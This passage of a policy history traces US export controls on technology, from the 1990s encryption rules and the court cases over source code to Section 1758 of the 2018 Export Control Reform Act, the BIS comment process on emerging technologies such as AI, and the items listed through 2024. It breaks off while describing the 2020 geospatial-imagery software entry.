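In June 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, and the team judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. A foreign availability claim based on that survey would have had a good chance of meeting the first three criteria. Quantity was the most difficult criterion to meet for etching tools, but it matters little for software, because one copy can supply a whole country.

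### Source code in court

The exclusion for published material, which normally exempts software that anyone can obtain from export controls, also did not cover encryption software. Clinton's order stated that the government controlled this software for its "functional capacity" rather than any "informational value". The Commerce rules therefore treated posting source code online as an export, but not mailing a printed book of the same code abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of the source code for PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt the program from them.

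Two academics challenged the distinction. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled two to one in his favor, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before a rehearing took place.

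Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code but that a substantial enough government interest could still justify regulating what the code does. It returned the case to the trial court because the export rules had changed.

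Neither Bernstein v. Department of Justice nor Junger v. Daley produced a lasting appeals court ruling that struck down an export control. The Junger ruling established that source code is speech, but the government could sometimes meet the standard the court set for restricting it.

The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private buyers in almost every country after a single technical review, and could sell "retail" products to foreign governments too. Anyone could post encryption source code publicly after sending the government the web address.

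### Whether a leaky control is worth having

Defenders of such controls argue that they can be useful even when buyers have alternatives. A buyer may need time to find the substitute, pay more for it, or settle for something worse, and the government learns from license applications who is buying what. Controls can also be symbolic. In 1989 GAO described one, on widely available chemicals and biological agents, that conveyed US opposition to weapons proliferation.

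The encryption controls did delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. American companies made most of the world's operating systems and web browsers, so millions of people abroad used weak encryption because it came with the software. A foreign availability test would have missed this effect because it measures what buyers can get, and most people never look for an alternative. Criminals and officials also use ordinary software, and intelligence agencies may have learned a great deal from their communications. How much they learned is classified, so the public record is not enough to judge the strongest part of the defenders' case.

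The controls were much less effective against a careful adversary. PGP was free and had been circulating abroad since 1991. A foreign army or a well-organized criminal group could use it or one of the foreign products without paying more or waiting longer.

Much of the burden fell on American companies, which had to maintain separate domestic and export versions or sell the weaker one everywhere. The National Academies had warned in 1991 that trying to control uncontrollable computer products damages US competitiveness and the credibility of export controls. Some of the harm long outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites, including American ones, fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, because developers had never removed support for them.

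The argument that export controls keep the government informed about the market holds up better, but the government can get that information without refusing any exports. After January 2000, officials gave up most encryption licensing but could still see much of the market, because they examined most commercial encryption products before their first export and received reports on some later sales.

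## 2018: Congress orders emerging technologies to be identified

A foreign investor who buys a tenth of a start-up and joins its board can learn a great deal about its technology, and needs no export license to do so if no entry on the control list describes that technology. Chinese participation in American venture deals grew quickly in the 2010s, and two authors at the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Defense Department office that works with commercial technology firms, set out to measure it.

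Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, reported that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017, compared with an average of about 6 percent from 2010 to 2015. They invested in artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles, robotics, virtual reality and gene editing, the same fields that American investors favored. The percentage counts every deal in which a Chinese investor had any part, so it doesn't measure China's share of the money or how much technology was transferred.

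The government had little power over these deals. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, could then examine only those that gave a foreigner control of the company. Export controls worked well enough for shipments of products, in the authors' view, but were not designed for early-stage technology. The Defense Department also had no agreed list of the emerging technologies it wanted to protect. It had begun a new list of critical technologies in 2016, five years after disbanding the working groups behind the old one. It still had to combine its offices' entries and decide which mattered most.

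The study circulated inside the government from early 2017, about a year before the public saw it, according to MacroPolo (2018), a research group that follows the Chinese economy.

### From investment review to export control

By then David Hanke, an aide to Senator John Cornyn of Texas, was working on a bill to widen CFIUS's powers. Hanke (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes the study as part of the analysis behind the bill. The sponsors had in mind minority investments in start-ups and joint ventures in China. Through a joint venture, an American company could teach a Chinese partner to make a product without selling any part of itself.

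Cornyn's bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), would have let CFIUS review both. The bill covered joint ventures in which an American critical technology company contributed both intellectual property and "associated support" to a foreign person, other than through an ordinary customer relationship. Companies with large operations in China fought this clause, and the sponsors dropped it. Under the compromise that replaced it, the export control system would identify the sensitive technologies and control their transfer.

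Hanke attributes this to lobbying. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, and his colleagues at the law firm Akin Gump give a different account in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). They argue that CFIUS would have had to review many harmless joint ventures, yet would have missed the same technology whenever a company sold it. An export control applies whatever form the deal takes. Hanke answers that an investor also gains contacts, insight into research plans and leverage over the company, which an export license does not address. That is a good reason to review investments but a weaker one for the joint-venture clause, which was meant to stop technology transfers.

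The two chambers also disagreed about who would decide which technologies were sensitive. The Senate's version, passed in June 2018, let CFIUS decide. In the House's version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), an emerging technology counted as critical only if the export control system already controlled it. The negotiators adopted the House's approach and moved the mandate to identify technologies from the investment bill, where the Senate Banking Committee had put it, to Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. Both acts became law on August 13, 2018.

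CFIUS gained power to review minority investments that bring a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a say in decisions about technology. But for a start-up with no sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure, that power applies only if its technology is "critical". Hanke gives the example of a Chinese or Russian state company that buys 10 percent of an American quantum computing firm and takes a board seat. CFIUS could not review that deal until an export control covered the technology.

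### Two words without definitions

According to Hanke, the drafters used "emerging" for new technologies that start-ups and other small companies were developing, and included the term mainly to give CFIUS jurisdiction over minority investments. They used "foundational" for mature technologies, such as older generations of semiconductors. Commerce had relaxed the controls on these, but American companies still held know-how that a Chinese joint-venture partner would want.

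The Act contains neither explanation. Cornyn's 2017 bill had at least described emerging technologies as those that "could be essential" to keeping, widening or gaining a technological lead over countries that threatened US security. Section 1758 requires only that a technology be essential to national security and not already be on the main existing lists, such as those for arms, nuclear equipment and multilaterally controlled goods. The change from "could be essential" to "are essential" makes the test harder to meet, especially for a young technology whose uses nobody yet knows.

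Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) points out that the law does not define "national security" either. Wolf and his colleagues read the word "essential" as ruling out controls for purely economic ends, which some participants in the debate had discussed. They also note that the Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. On that reading, the mandate covers know-how but not goods or software.

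### What the section requires

PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* reprints Section 1758 in full, and the U.S. Code shows no amendments as of April 2026. The President must set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and any other agencies needed. The agencies must draw on public information, classified intelligence, what CFIUS learns from its cases, and the advice of Commerce's technical advisory committees. One of these, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, must look for technologies that may be developed over the next five or ten years, and at least half its members should hold security clearances.

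The agencies must then take three matters into account:

- the development of these technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effectively controls would limit their spread abroad.

The section does not require the agencies to drop a control that does badly on all three of these factors, though Cremean treats them as a three-part test for controls on AI. Cremean also expects courts to uphold agency decisions on exports. Companies therefore have to make their case during the required notice and comment period. Wolf and his colleagues advised them to name the foreign supplier and attach its brochures, because just saying that a technology is widely available would not help officials.

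Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate controls" on it. Commerce can choose how strict they are after considering the likely end uses and end users and the countries to which the United States already restricts exports. It must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. If a joint venture applies for the license, Commerce may ask who owns the foreign partner, a provision that still reflects Hanke's original concern.

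If a multilateral regime has not adopted the control three years after the State Department's required proposal, the agency in charge "may determine" whether national security warrants keeping it. The three years start only when State makes the proposal, and the section sets no deadline for doing so. A unilateral control does not lapse by itself, and the statute does not contain the three-year limit on such controls that Hanke describes. It also does not contain the duty that Wolf and his colleagues describe, to propose each control annually for three years. Under the 1979 Act, a President who overrode a finding of foreign availability could keep the control for at most 18 months.

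Commerce must report on this work at least every 180 days to CFIUS and to eight congressional committees. The section sets no deadline for identifying the first technology, and it does not require the government to publish a single list.

Most of these powers were not new. The temporary class for unlisted items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2012, could already cover any item that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. BIS said at the time that such items were typically emerging technologies. Congress turned that option into a duty, and the technologies identified would determine which start-up investments CFIUS could review.

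### Interim controls

Commerce may also act through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". BIS could already send these "is informed" letters in several specific situations, and Section 1758 extends that power to any emerging or foundational technology. Wolf and his colleagues give the example of a foreign joint-venture partner that plans to misuse an unlisted technology released to it. BIS could stop that transfer with one letter, without putting the partner on the Entity List or controlling the technology for everyone. The lawyers regard this as the case-by-case power that the bill's sponsors had wanted for CFIUS.

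A letter also needs no general definition. It can name the company, the product and the recipient, so the company knows exactly what it may not send. But competitors with similar technology can still export unless they get letters too.

The text leaves some doubt about how early BIS can act. The power covers technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process, and that process must include a comment period. A strict reading would make BIS wait for public comments before sending a letter. Wolf and his colleagues read the section as allowing interim controls before BIS issues any general regulation. Their reading fits the word "interim" better, though it leaves open how much of the identification must come first. The section also sets no end date for an interim control. The government used this power in June 2026, when it required licenses for two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

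### What the exceptions exclude

Subsection (b)(4) forbids Commerce to use its powers under the section on technology that another law bars the government from regulating, or that is "described in section 1702(b)", a provision of the 1977 emergency powers law. Section 1702(b), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value, donations such as food and medicine, ordinary travel, and "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and news wires.

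Informational materials are therefore protected, but it is unclear how far. Since "technology" in the 2018 Act means information, a broad reading would exempt almost everything Section 1758 was supposed to control. Section 1702(b) used to prevent this by not protecting exports controlled under the national security section of the 1979 Act, or under its foreign policy section for nonproliferation or counterterrorism. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left the references to them in place.

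If the limit disappeared with the repealed sections, a chipmaker's unpublished production recipe could count as protected information. If it carries over to the controls that replaced them, the exception mainly protects books, articles and similar material. The narrower reading seems likelier, because the broader one would leave Section 1758 with almost nothing to control, but the text is unclear. The export regulations separately exclude published technology, but that exclusion is a BIS rule, and Wolf and his colleagues note that the Act leaves BIS free to amend most of its definitions.

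The remaining exceptions are optional. Commerce may write its own, and it does not have to require a license when an American company:

- sells a finished item, with the technology that goes with it, that it generally offers to customers;
- sells a product together with integration or similar services that it generally offers;
- transfers equipment and the know-how to operate it, if the recipient could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies;
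- buys goods or services from a foreign supplier that gains no other right to use the American technology;
- contributes to an industry standard.

Commerce may still require a license in any of these cases. But the exceptions override the minimum for embargoed countries, so it need not require one for a standard product sold to customers in China. The reasoning is close to that of the Bucy panel in 1976, which worried less about selling a product than about teaching the buyer to make it.

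### Too early to describe, too late to control

Suppose one American laboratory has a promising new kind of battery. Nobody abroad has it, so a control could still stop it from spreading. But the inventors don't yet know which materials will work, how much energy the battery will store or whether an army would want it. Putting "advanced battery technology" on the control list would also cover companies that make batteries for cars and phones. Officials couldn't set a numerical threshold without a product to measure. The control might also require licenses for the laboratory's foreign researchers and discourage foreign investors, at a stage when the work depends on both.

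A few years later the battery has a data sheet, and the official can write a precise entry. By then foreign laboratories have probably read the papers, hired some of the graduates and built something similar. A control at that point would do less harm to American research, but it would also achieve much less.

In November 2018 Wolf and his colleagues proposed that a technology should count as emerging only if it is immature, has a specific and identifiable military or intelligence use or advantage, and is neither available nor under development abroad. Few commercial technologies would meet all of these conditions. Each condition follows closely from the Act's own language, although companies would naturally prefer a narrow definition.

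Brown and Singh's own study contained evidence that several of the fields it named were past that point. A Chinese company, DJI, had about 70 percent of the world market for consumer drones. China's fastest supercomputer ran on processors designed and made in China, while its predecessor had used Intel's. Brown and Singh thought the race in artificial intelligence was already close.

Foundational technologies have the opposite problem. An older generation of chips is easy to describe, but mature technologies have usually had time to spread, and Commerce had already relaxed controls on many of them. A control can still be useful when a product is common but only a few companies know how to make it well. The control then has to describe that know-how, which is harder to measure than the product.

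Making a control multilateral adds further delay. Hanke estimates that the Wassenaar Arrangement process takes two to three years, and a start-up may have a different product and different owners by then. For investment reviews, he would prefer broad categories chosen by CFIUS itself. CFIUS can work with a loose category because its officials examine each deal, but exporters need an exact description. Congress used the same control list entries for export controls and investment reviews, so an entry precise enough for exporters may come too late, or cover too little, to bring a start-up's investors under review.

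## 2018 to 2019: Fourteen categories and 246 public comments

Three months after Congress ordered the government to identify emerging technologies, the agency in charge asked the public how to do it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) came out on November 19 as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the form an agency uses to collect information before it drafts a rule. The Bureau (BIS) asked for comments on seven matters:

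- how to define emerging technology;
- what criteria would show that a specific technology is important to national security;
- where to look for such technologies;
- which other categories deserved review;
- how far the technologies had developed in the United States and abroad;
- how controls would affect American technological leadership;
- what other approaches might work, including how mature a technology should be before BIS considers controlling it.

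BIS expected the answers to lead to proposed new entries on the Commerce Control List. It did not seek to control fundamental research or anything else outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It left foundational technologies for a separate notice, which it issued in 2020. Lawyers at Akin Gump described the notice as the start of the "most complex, intellectually challenging and economically significant effort" to identify so many undefined technologies at once.

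The public had 30 days to comment. Four university groups objected that this was too short for such a technical subject, according to the Association of American Universities' *Associations Seek Extension of Comment Period for Proposed Export Controls Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) then extended the deadline to January 10, 2019.

### The list

BIS named fourteen "representative" categories and gave 45 numbered samples, plus an unnumbered line for faceprints and voiceprints. Two categories had no samples.

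| Category | Samples |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Nanobiology; synthetic biology; genomic and genetic engineering; neurotech |
| Artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning | Eleven, listed below |
| Position, navigation and timing | None |
| Microprocessors | Systems-on-chip; stacked memory on chip |
| Advanced computing | Memory-centric logic |
| Data analytics | Visualization; automated analysis algorithms; context-aware computing |
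| Quantum information and sensing | Quantum computing, encryption and sensing |
| Logistics | Mobile electric power; modeling and simulation; total asset visibility; distribution-based logistics systems |
| Additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing | None |
| Robotics | Micro-drones and micro-robots; swarming; self-assembling robots; molecular robotics; robot compliers; smart dust |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Neural-controlled, mind-machine, direct neural and brain-machine interfaces |
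| Hypersonics | Flight control algorithms; propulsion; thermal protection; specialized materials |
| Advanced materials | Adaptive camouflage; functional textiles; biomaterials |
| Advanced surveillance | Faceprint and voiceprint technologies |

The AI category had more samples than any other:

1. neural networks and deep learning, such as brain modelling, time series prediction and classification;
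2. evolution and genetic computation;
3. reinforcement learning;
4. computer vision, such as object recognition;
5. expert systems, such as decision support and teaching systems;
6. speech and audio processing;
7. natural language processing, such as machine translation;
8. planning, such as scheduling and game playing;
9. audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes;
10. AI cloud technologies;
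11. AI chipsets.

The samples varied widely in breadth. Adaptive camouflage has an obvious military use, while engineers in almost every industry use modeling and simulation. Several of the AI samples overlapped. A phone's voice assistant recognizes speech, processes language, relies on neural networks, and may run partly on cloud services and special chips, so it could have fallen under five of the eleven AI samples.

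Nova Daly, a former Treasury official who had run the CFIUS process, told the Senate Banking Committee on July 18, 2019, that the fourteen categories in many ways mirrored Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's industrial plan (*Export Control Reform Implementation*, 2020). A list that mirrors a rival's plan shows what the rival wants, but BIS still had to work out which of those technologies the United States could keep to itself.

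### Neural networks as a control list entry

If BIS had copied the first AI line onto the control list unchanged, exporters would have needed a license to send "neural network and deep learning technology" to China. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program gives good answers on many examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

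A student who trains a small network to recognize handwritten digits is doing "classification", one of the examples BIS gave. The EAR exclude teaching in a university's catalogue courses, so a lecture on the subject in such a course would have been exempt. A company teaching the same material to its new engineers would have had to rely on the exclusion for published information and check that its slides contained only material that was already public.

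Phones in 2018 used neural networks to find faces in photographs. Whether a phone would have needed an export license depends on how one reads Section 1758. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chipmakers, agreed with Wolf and his colleagues that the section covers only know-how. On that reading, a manufacturer could freely export the phone to China but not its unpublished method for training the camera's network. A Chinese citizen on the camera team in California might have needed a license to see a colleague's work. If the section also covered software, the entry would have applied to the program in every phone as well.

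Programmers around the world built neural networks with free code libraries such as TensorFlow and Keras. Watney (2019) pointed out in *Comments of the R Street Institute* that American companies supplied these libraries and many of the cloud platforms that foreign developers used. The published exclusion would have kept the public versions outside the EAR, but an unreleased improvement might have needed a license until it went online.

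This entry would have worked badly as a security measure. Researchers published many of the best methods of the time, so those could still have been exported without a license, while a start-up would have needed one to export its private method for building a spam filter.

A usable entry would have had to be far narrower. A navy, for example, might want a network that identifies submarines from underwater sound. An official drafting a control on that would have had to add:

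- what exactly is controlled, such as the training method, the source code or the trained network;
- the task, here telling submarines apart by sound;
- a level of accuracy, and a standard test for measuring it;
- a limit to the know-how that is "required" to reach that level, so that general methods stay free;
- exclusions for neighboring uses, such as tracking whales.

The test is the hardest of these to write. The kind of standard test that works for a milling machine would not work for a network, because a network's accuracy depends on which recordings it classifies and how noisy they are. To let exporters test their own products, the government would have to give them recordings of submarines, which navies keep secret. A network trained on whale song can also be retrained on submarines, so its score before retraining is a poor guide to what a buyer could do with it.

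Ben Buchanan, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the senators that a machine learning system has three parts: an algorithm, data and computing power. In the submarine example, the sensitive part is mostly the data. Buchanan thought that classification and contracts protect data better than export controls do. The chipmakers' association added that existing rules covered know-how required to develop military items. A well-drafted entry would therefore have extended controls only to civilian work that happened to reach military performance.

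### The definitions commenters proposed

Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, write in *Defining "Emerging Technologies"* that they found more than 230 comments on the public docket, many asking for narrow controls. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged BIS to leave AI out altogether.

The Semiconductor Industry Association filed 31 pages, including a full definition that resembled the one Wolf and his colleagues had proposed in November but was stricter. A technology would need both a specific military, intelligence or terrorist use and a specific advantage for the United States, while Wolf and his colleagues had required only one of the two. BIS would have to show that the technology was essential to national security, and could not control it if doing so unilaterally would harm American research on it.

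Both definitions also excluded anything under development abroad, so a technology could not be controlled once any foreign laboratory had begun work on it. The association admitted that its standards were high but called them a distillation of the 2018 Act. However, the Act only tells agencies to take foreign development and harm to American research into account, while the association treated either one as enough to rule out a control.

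The same definition appears, nearly word for word, in the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), a joint letter from five associations that together represent all major American research universities. The two groups had evidently shared a draft. Engine's *Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), written on behalf of start-ups, also shares a sentence with the chipmakers' comment. The number of comments therefore overstates how many commenters formed their views independently.

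The Internet Association, which represented Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others, proposed a definition in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that was narrower in one respect. A technology had to give the United States a military advantage, so know-how that helped only with spying would not have counted. BIO (2019), the trade body for biotechnology companies, proposed a test of economic effects. Jason Matheny, who directed the Georgetown center where Buchanan worked, came closest to asking for tighter control in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019).

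| Commenter | What BIS should require of a control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Proof that only the United States has the technology | Foreign rivals would otherwise take the sales |
| Council on Governmental Relations | Specific technical parameters that an exporter can apply without military knowledge | Vague rules impede research |
| Internet Association | A detailed draft open to comment for at least 90 days, and no limits on sharing within a company | Companies develop technology with staff in many countries |
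| BIO | A prior assessment of the effect on research, investment and hiring | American leadership in biotechnology depends on all three |
| Engine | Named technologies and named dangerous uses | Unclear rules put off investors and cost small firms too much |
| Matheny | A target that is easy to define and track, and hard to copy | Software is easy to transfer or steal |

### Vague terms and foreign suppliers

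Many commenters objected that companies could not comply with controls this broad. The chipmakers' association noted that "systems-on-chip" could describe any chip that combines a processor with memory and input/output connections, and such chips had been on sale for decades. It also asked what "stacked memory on chip" meant, since the industry has no standard definition. The association and the universities both wanted BIS to avoid the phrase "capable for use with". A company that makes ordinary chips does not know what a missile needs, and an engineer could build almost any application around almost any chip.

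Eric Hirschhorn, who headed BIS under President Obama, made a legal version of this objection to the Senate committee. Due process requires a rule to be clear about what it forbids, and Hirschhorn thought officials could not write such a rule until a technology had fairly specific applications. Matheny expected that under a vague rule on AI, careful researchers would share less than the law allowed and careless ones would use the ambiguity to avoid complying.

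BIS had not proposed the fourteen categories as entries. The chipmakers' association acknowledged that investors and foreign partners often misunderstood this, and Senator Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman, thought BIS "very unlikely" to designate all of AI. But someone still had to turn the categories into entries, and the submarine example suggests that this was difficult because of the technology itself, not just because of careless drafting in the notice.

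Commenters also argued that buyers could already get much of this technology abroad. Lichtenbaum and colleagues report that Amazon considered five of the categories, including AI, to be "ubiquitous" and therefore not emerging. *Export Control Comments Urge Caution* (Cassella, 2019) reports that the software industry's association told BIS that some categories had existed for decades. The chipmakers attached a list of foreign developers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Horizon Robotics in China and Graphcore in Britain for AI chips, and D-Wave in Canada for quantum computers.

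The list shows that other countries were working in these fields, but not that their products were as good as American ones or available in sufficient quantity, as the government's foreign availability test requires. The association argued that companies rarely know their competitors' technical capabilities, so BIS should generally accept a reasonably supported statement that a named rival could fill the gap. That test would be quick, but it would let an exporter defeat a control by pointing to a much weaker product. The objection was sound for widely used AI methods such as object recognition, but for chips it depended on performance figures that the list did not contain.

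### Published research and foreign staff

The university associations were pleased that BIS had left fundamental research alone and mainly wanted that to continue. Matheny pointed out that many leading AI researchers shared code, data and results even where their work did not meet the legal definition of fundamental research and so fell outside the exclusion, and that a control might drive them away from American companies. Buchanan told the senators that AI researchers usually posted an advance online as soon as they made it, and that decades of attempts to control computer code had mostly failed.

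Security officials had a reasonable answer for work that nobody intends to publish. Hirschhorn said that the problems at universities arose with graduate students on funded projects, and that some universities treated export controls as rules for businesses. Daly wanted universities to know who was funding each project, because foreign governments were trying to acquire their research. Neither argument applies to an algorithm that is already public. The objection to controlling published methods is based on how AI researchers work.

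The dispute over foreign staff was harder to settle. Google asked for an exemption from the deemed-export rule. The chipmakers asked for one that covered regular full-time employees. They pointed out that if a foreign engineer invented something that BIS then controlled, the employer might need a license to let the engineer keep working on it.

Schwarber (2019), in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, reported a similar worry among physicists. The American Physical Society, the Optical Society and other groups told BIS that few people could do quantum research and that many of them, including Chinese researchers, were not US citizens. The National Venture Capital Association said that licenses would be a tremendous burden for start-ups that hire from abroad. The Internet Association said that hiring and research decisions move too fast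 to wait for a license, so a license requirement often works as a ban, even though a company can in theory get a license.

These burdens were real and would have fallen on American research as well as the companies. But the people who know how to make a technology are also the best means of transferring it, as the Bucy panel had warned in 1976. If BIS exempted every full-time employee, it would give up control over that channel inside the United States. The chipmakers argued that Congress had worried about foreign investors and governments and had not discussed employees. That is a fair point about what Congress intended, but it does not reduce the risk.

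### Revenue and work moving abroad

American chipmakers had about half of the world market and spent 18 percent of their revenue on research, according to their association. A control that cut their foreign sales would also cut the research money that kept them ahead. Some member companies reported that multinational customers were already designing American chips out of their products because they feared losing access to the chips.

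Here the commenters were mostly describing their own costs. The 2018 Act made those costs relevant, but the 18 percent figure does not show how much a narrow control would cost. The association's reading of the law also weakens the argument, because if BIS could control only know-how under Section 1758, companies could go on selling finished chips. Chipmakers would still lose some sales, because they share technical information with customers who are designing new products.

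The association had better evidence that strict unilateral controls drive work overseas. In the late 1990s Congress required the government to control all commercial satellites and their technology as strictly as weapons. Companies in allied countries, which faced fewer restrictions, built competing products. In 2011 the Defense and State Departments reported that the rules had helped speed the American industry's loss of market share. Hirschhorn told the senators that strict American controls had also encouraged foreign competitors in machine tools and thermal imaging.

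The satellite rules covered a whole industry that already had foreign competitors, so they are a poor guide to a narrow control on something that only Americans can make. Daly told the committee that the United States should seek its allies' agreement but act alone where appropriate. The chipmakers asked BIS to wait until a multilateral regime had agreed to each control. Waiting would protect them from unequal rules but also give other countries time to catch up. Evans (2019), in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, put the delay between identifying a technology and reaching international agreement at up to four years. Evans therefore recommended defining only the narrowest band of technology that the United States could be sure it would have, and other countries would lack, for that long.

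Several commenters also feared that the government would use export controls for trade policy. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe a November 2018 speech in which Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, linked jobs in emerging industries to national security. Senator Chris Van Hollen complained that the President had treated penalties against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei as bargaining chips. Hirschhorn objected that allies had long suspected that American controls served American business, and would be less willing to join them if that became true. Losing allies' support would weaken the controls, since most of them work only if allies join.

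### Controlling the equipment instead

Matheny's comment to BIS was unusual because it recommended a specific target. Matheny opposed general controls on AI software, saying that nobody could practically list all the algorithms, architectures, datasets and "parameter weights" that made up AI work, but would have allowed controls on a few dangerous uses, such as automated censorship and biometric mass surveillance.

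Matheny also opposed controls on AI chips, arguing that they would push other countries to make their own. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer project, China used processors of its own design in the TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest computer for two years.

The machines that make chips were a better target. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced more than 90 percent of them. An advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million and was too large and delicate to smuggle easily. Existing controls on this equipment had not led other countries to develop substitutes, because it was so hard to build.

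Buchanan reached a similar view in July. The computing power used to train leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and computers, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects. Buchanan expected that if export controls could help manage AI at all, they would do so by restricting hardware, probably the equipment for making specialized chips, and only with allied support.

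Some companies suggested controlling particular buyers or uses instead of technologies. Microsoft favored this in its 2019 comment, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues. Microsoft and OpenAI later proposed building protections into the technology itself (Microsoft, 2020). IBM told BIS that it had called for new controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, but thought that many of the fourteen categories included widely used products.

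BIS learned much less about which technologies to list. The Internet Association said it had no time to comment on specific technologies in detail. The chipmakers' association reported that some members would not answer certain questions because their replies would be public, and it asked for a confidential channel. Companies also had little reason to nominate their own products for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) later proposed controlling the software that runs DNA synthesis machines, and noted that none of the biotechnology comments had specifically addressed export controls on it.

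At the hearing, Daly said that BIS would soon propose a first group of emerging technologies. Senator Jon Tester complained that the administration had sent nobody to answer questions. Hirschhorn said that BIS was "one deep" in technical staff, so nobody could take over if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke a leg. In written testimony, he doubted that the search for emerging and foundational technologies would produce significant results.

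## 2020 to 2024: What was actually listed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added five emerging technologies to the Commerce Control List on May 23, 2019, before Nova Daly told the Senate committee in July that it would soon propose a first group. It did so without a proposal because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the five the previous December. BIS usually adopts a year's Wassenaar changes in one notice, but according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’*, it published these early because it considered them "recently developed or developing technologies" essential to national security. They included microwave transistors, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and aircraft that launch rockets into space.

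Most later listings followed the same pattern. The table lists the technologies that BIS identified under Section 1758 up to January 2023 and the rule it coordinated with allies in September 2024.

| Date | Item | Had a regime already agreed it? | Closest 2018 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Five items, including microwave transistors and quantum-resistant encryption | Yes, Wassenaar | Mostly none; the encryption is close to quantum |
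| January 2020 | Software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery | No | AI |
| June 2020 | Precursor chemicals; single-use cultivation chambers | Yes, Australia Group | None |
| October 2020 | Six items, including hybrid 3D printers, chipmaking know-how and surveillance software | Yes, Wassenaar | Additive manufacturing; loosely, microprocessors and surveillance |
| October 2021 | Software for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers | Yes, Australia Group | Biotechnology |
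| August 2022 | Two semiconductor materials; chip design software; engine combustion know-how | Yes, Wassenaar | Loosely, advanced materials, microprocessors and hypersonics |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | Yes, Australia Group, after BIS had proposed them | Biotechnology |
| September 2024 | Quantum computers and parts; chipmaking tools; metal 3D printers | No, but several allies had adopted the same controls | Quantum; additive manufacturing; loosely, microprocessors |

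### Thirty-six out of thirty-seven

*Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021), delivered to the congressional US-China commission when Pelter was acting head of BIS, reported that the government had identified 37 emerging technologies in four rules, and that multilateral regimes also controlled 36 of them, or 97 percent. By January 2023 BIS had added nine more, all of which a regime had accepted before the final rule, bringing the total controlled or accepted by a regime to 45 of 46.

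The item totals overstate the effort. Subtracting the other three rules from Pelter's count leaves 25 items for June 2020, one more than Rafaelof found, and most of them were chemicals. Six of the seven rules came from the multilateral regimes.

The listings also did little to expand investment reviews, because nearly all of them came from the multilateral regimes. Items on the multilateral lists already count as "critical technologies" for CFIUS, so 45 of the 46 would have counted without the Section 1758 label. For those items, the label mainly meant earlier publication. Only the geospatial software entry extended CFIUS's reach as Congress had wanted, and that entry was temporary.

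### The geospatial software entry, clause by clause

In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security put one kind of program for analyzing geospatial imagery in its temporary class for unlisted items, under the number 0D521 (*Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, 2020). Geospatial imagery means pictures of the Earth's surface tied to known locations, usually taken from satellites or aircraft.

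The opening words limited the entry to geospatial software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyze imagery and point clouds. "Specially designed" is a defined term in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that leaves out much general-purpose software. A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters and combines what they detect. A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as a laser scanner produces. The program also had to do all four of the following:

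1. **Let a user mark objects on screen.** Through a graphical interface, the user picks out objects such as vehicles or houses and collects positive samples, which show the object, and negative samples, which do not. A tool that an engineer runs with typed commands would not meet this clause.
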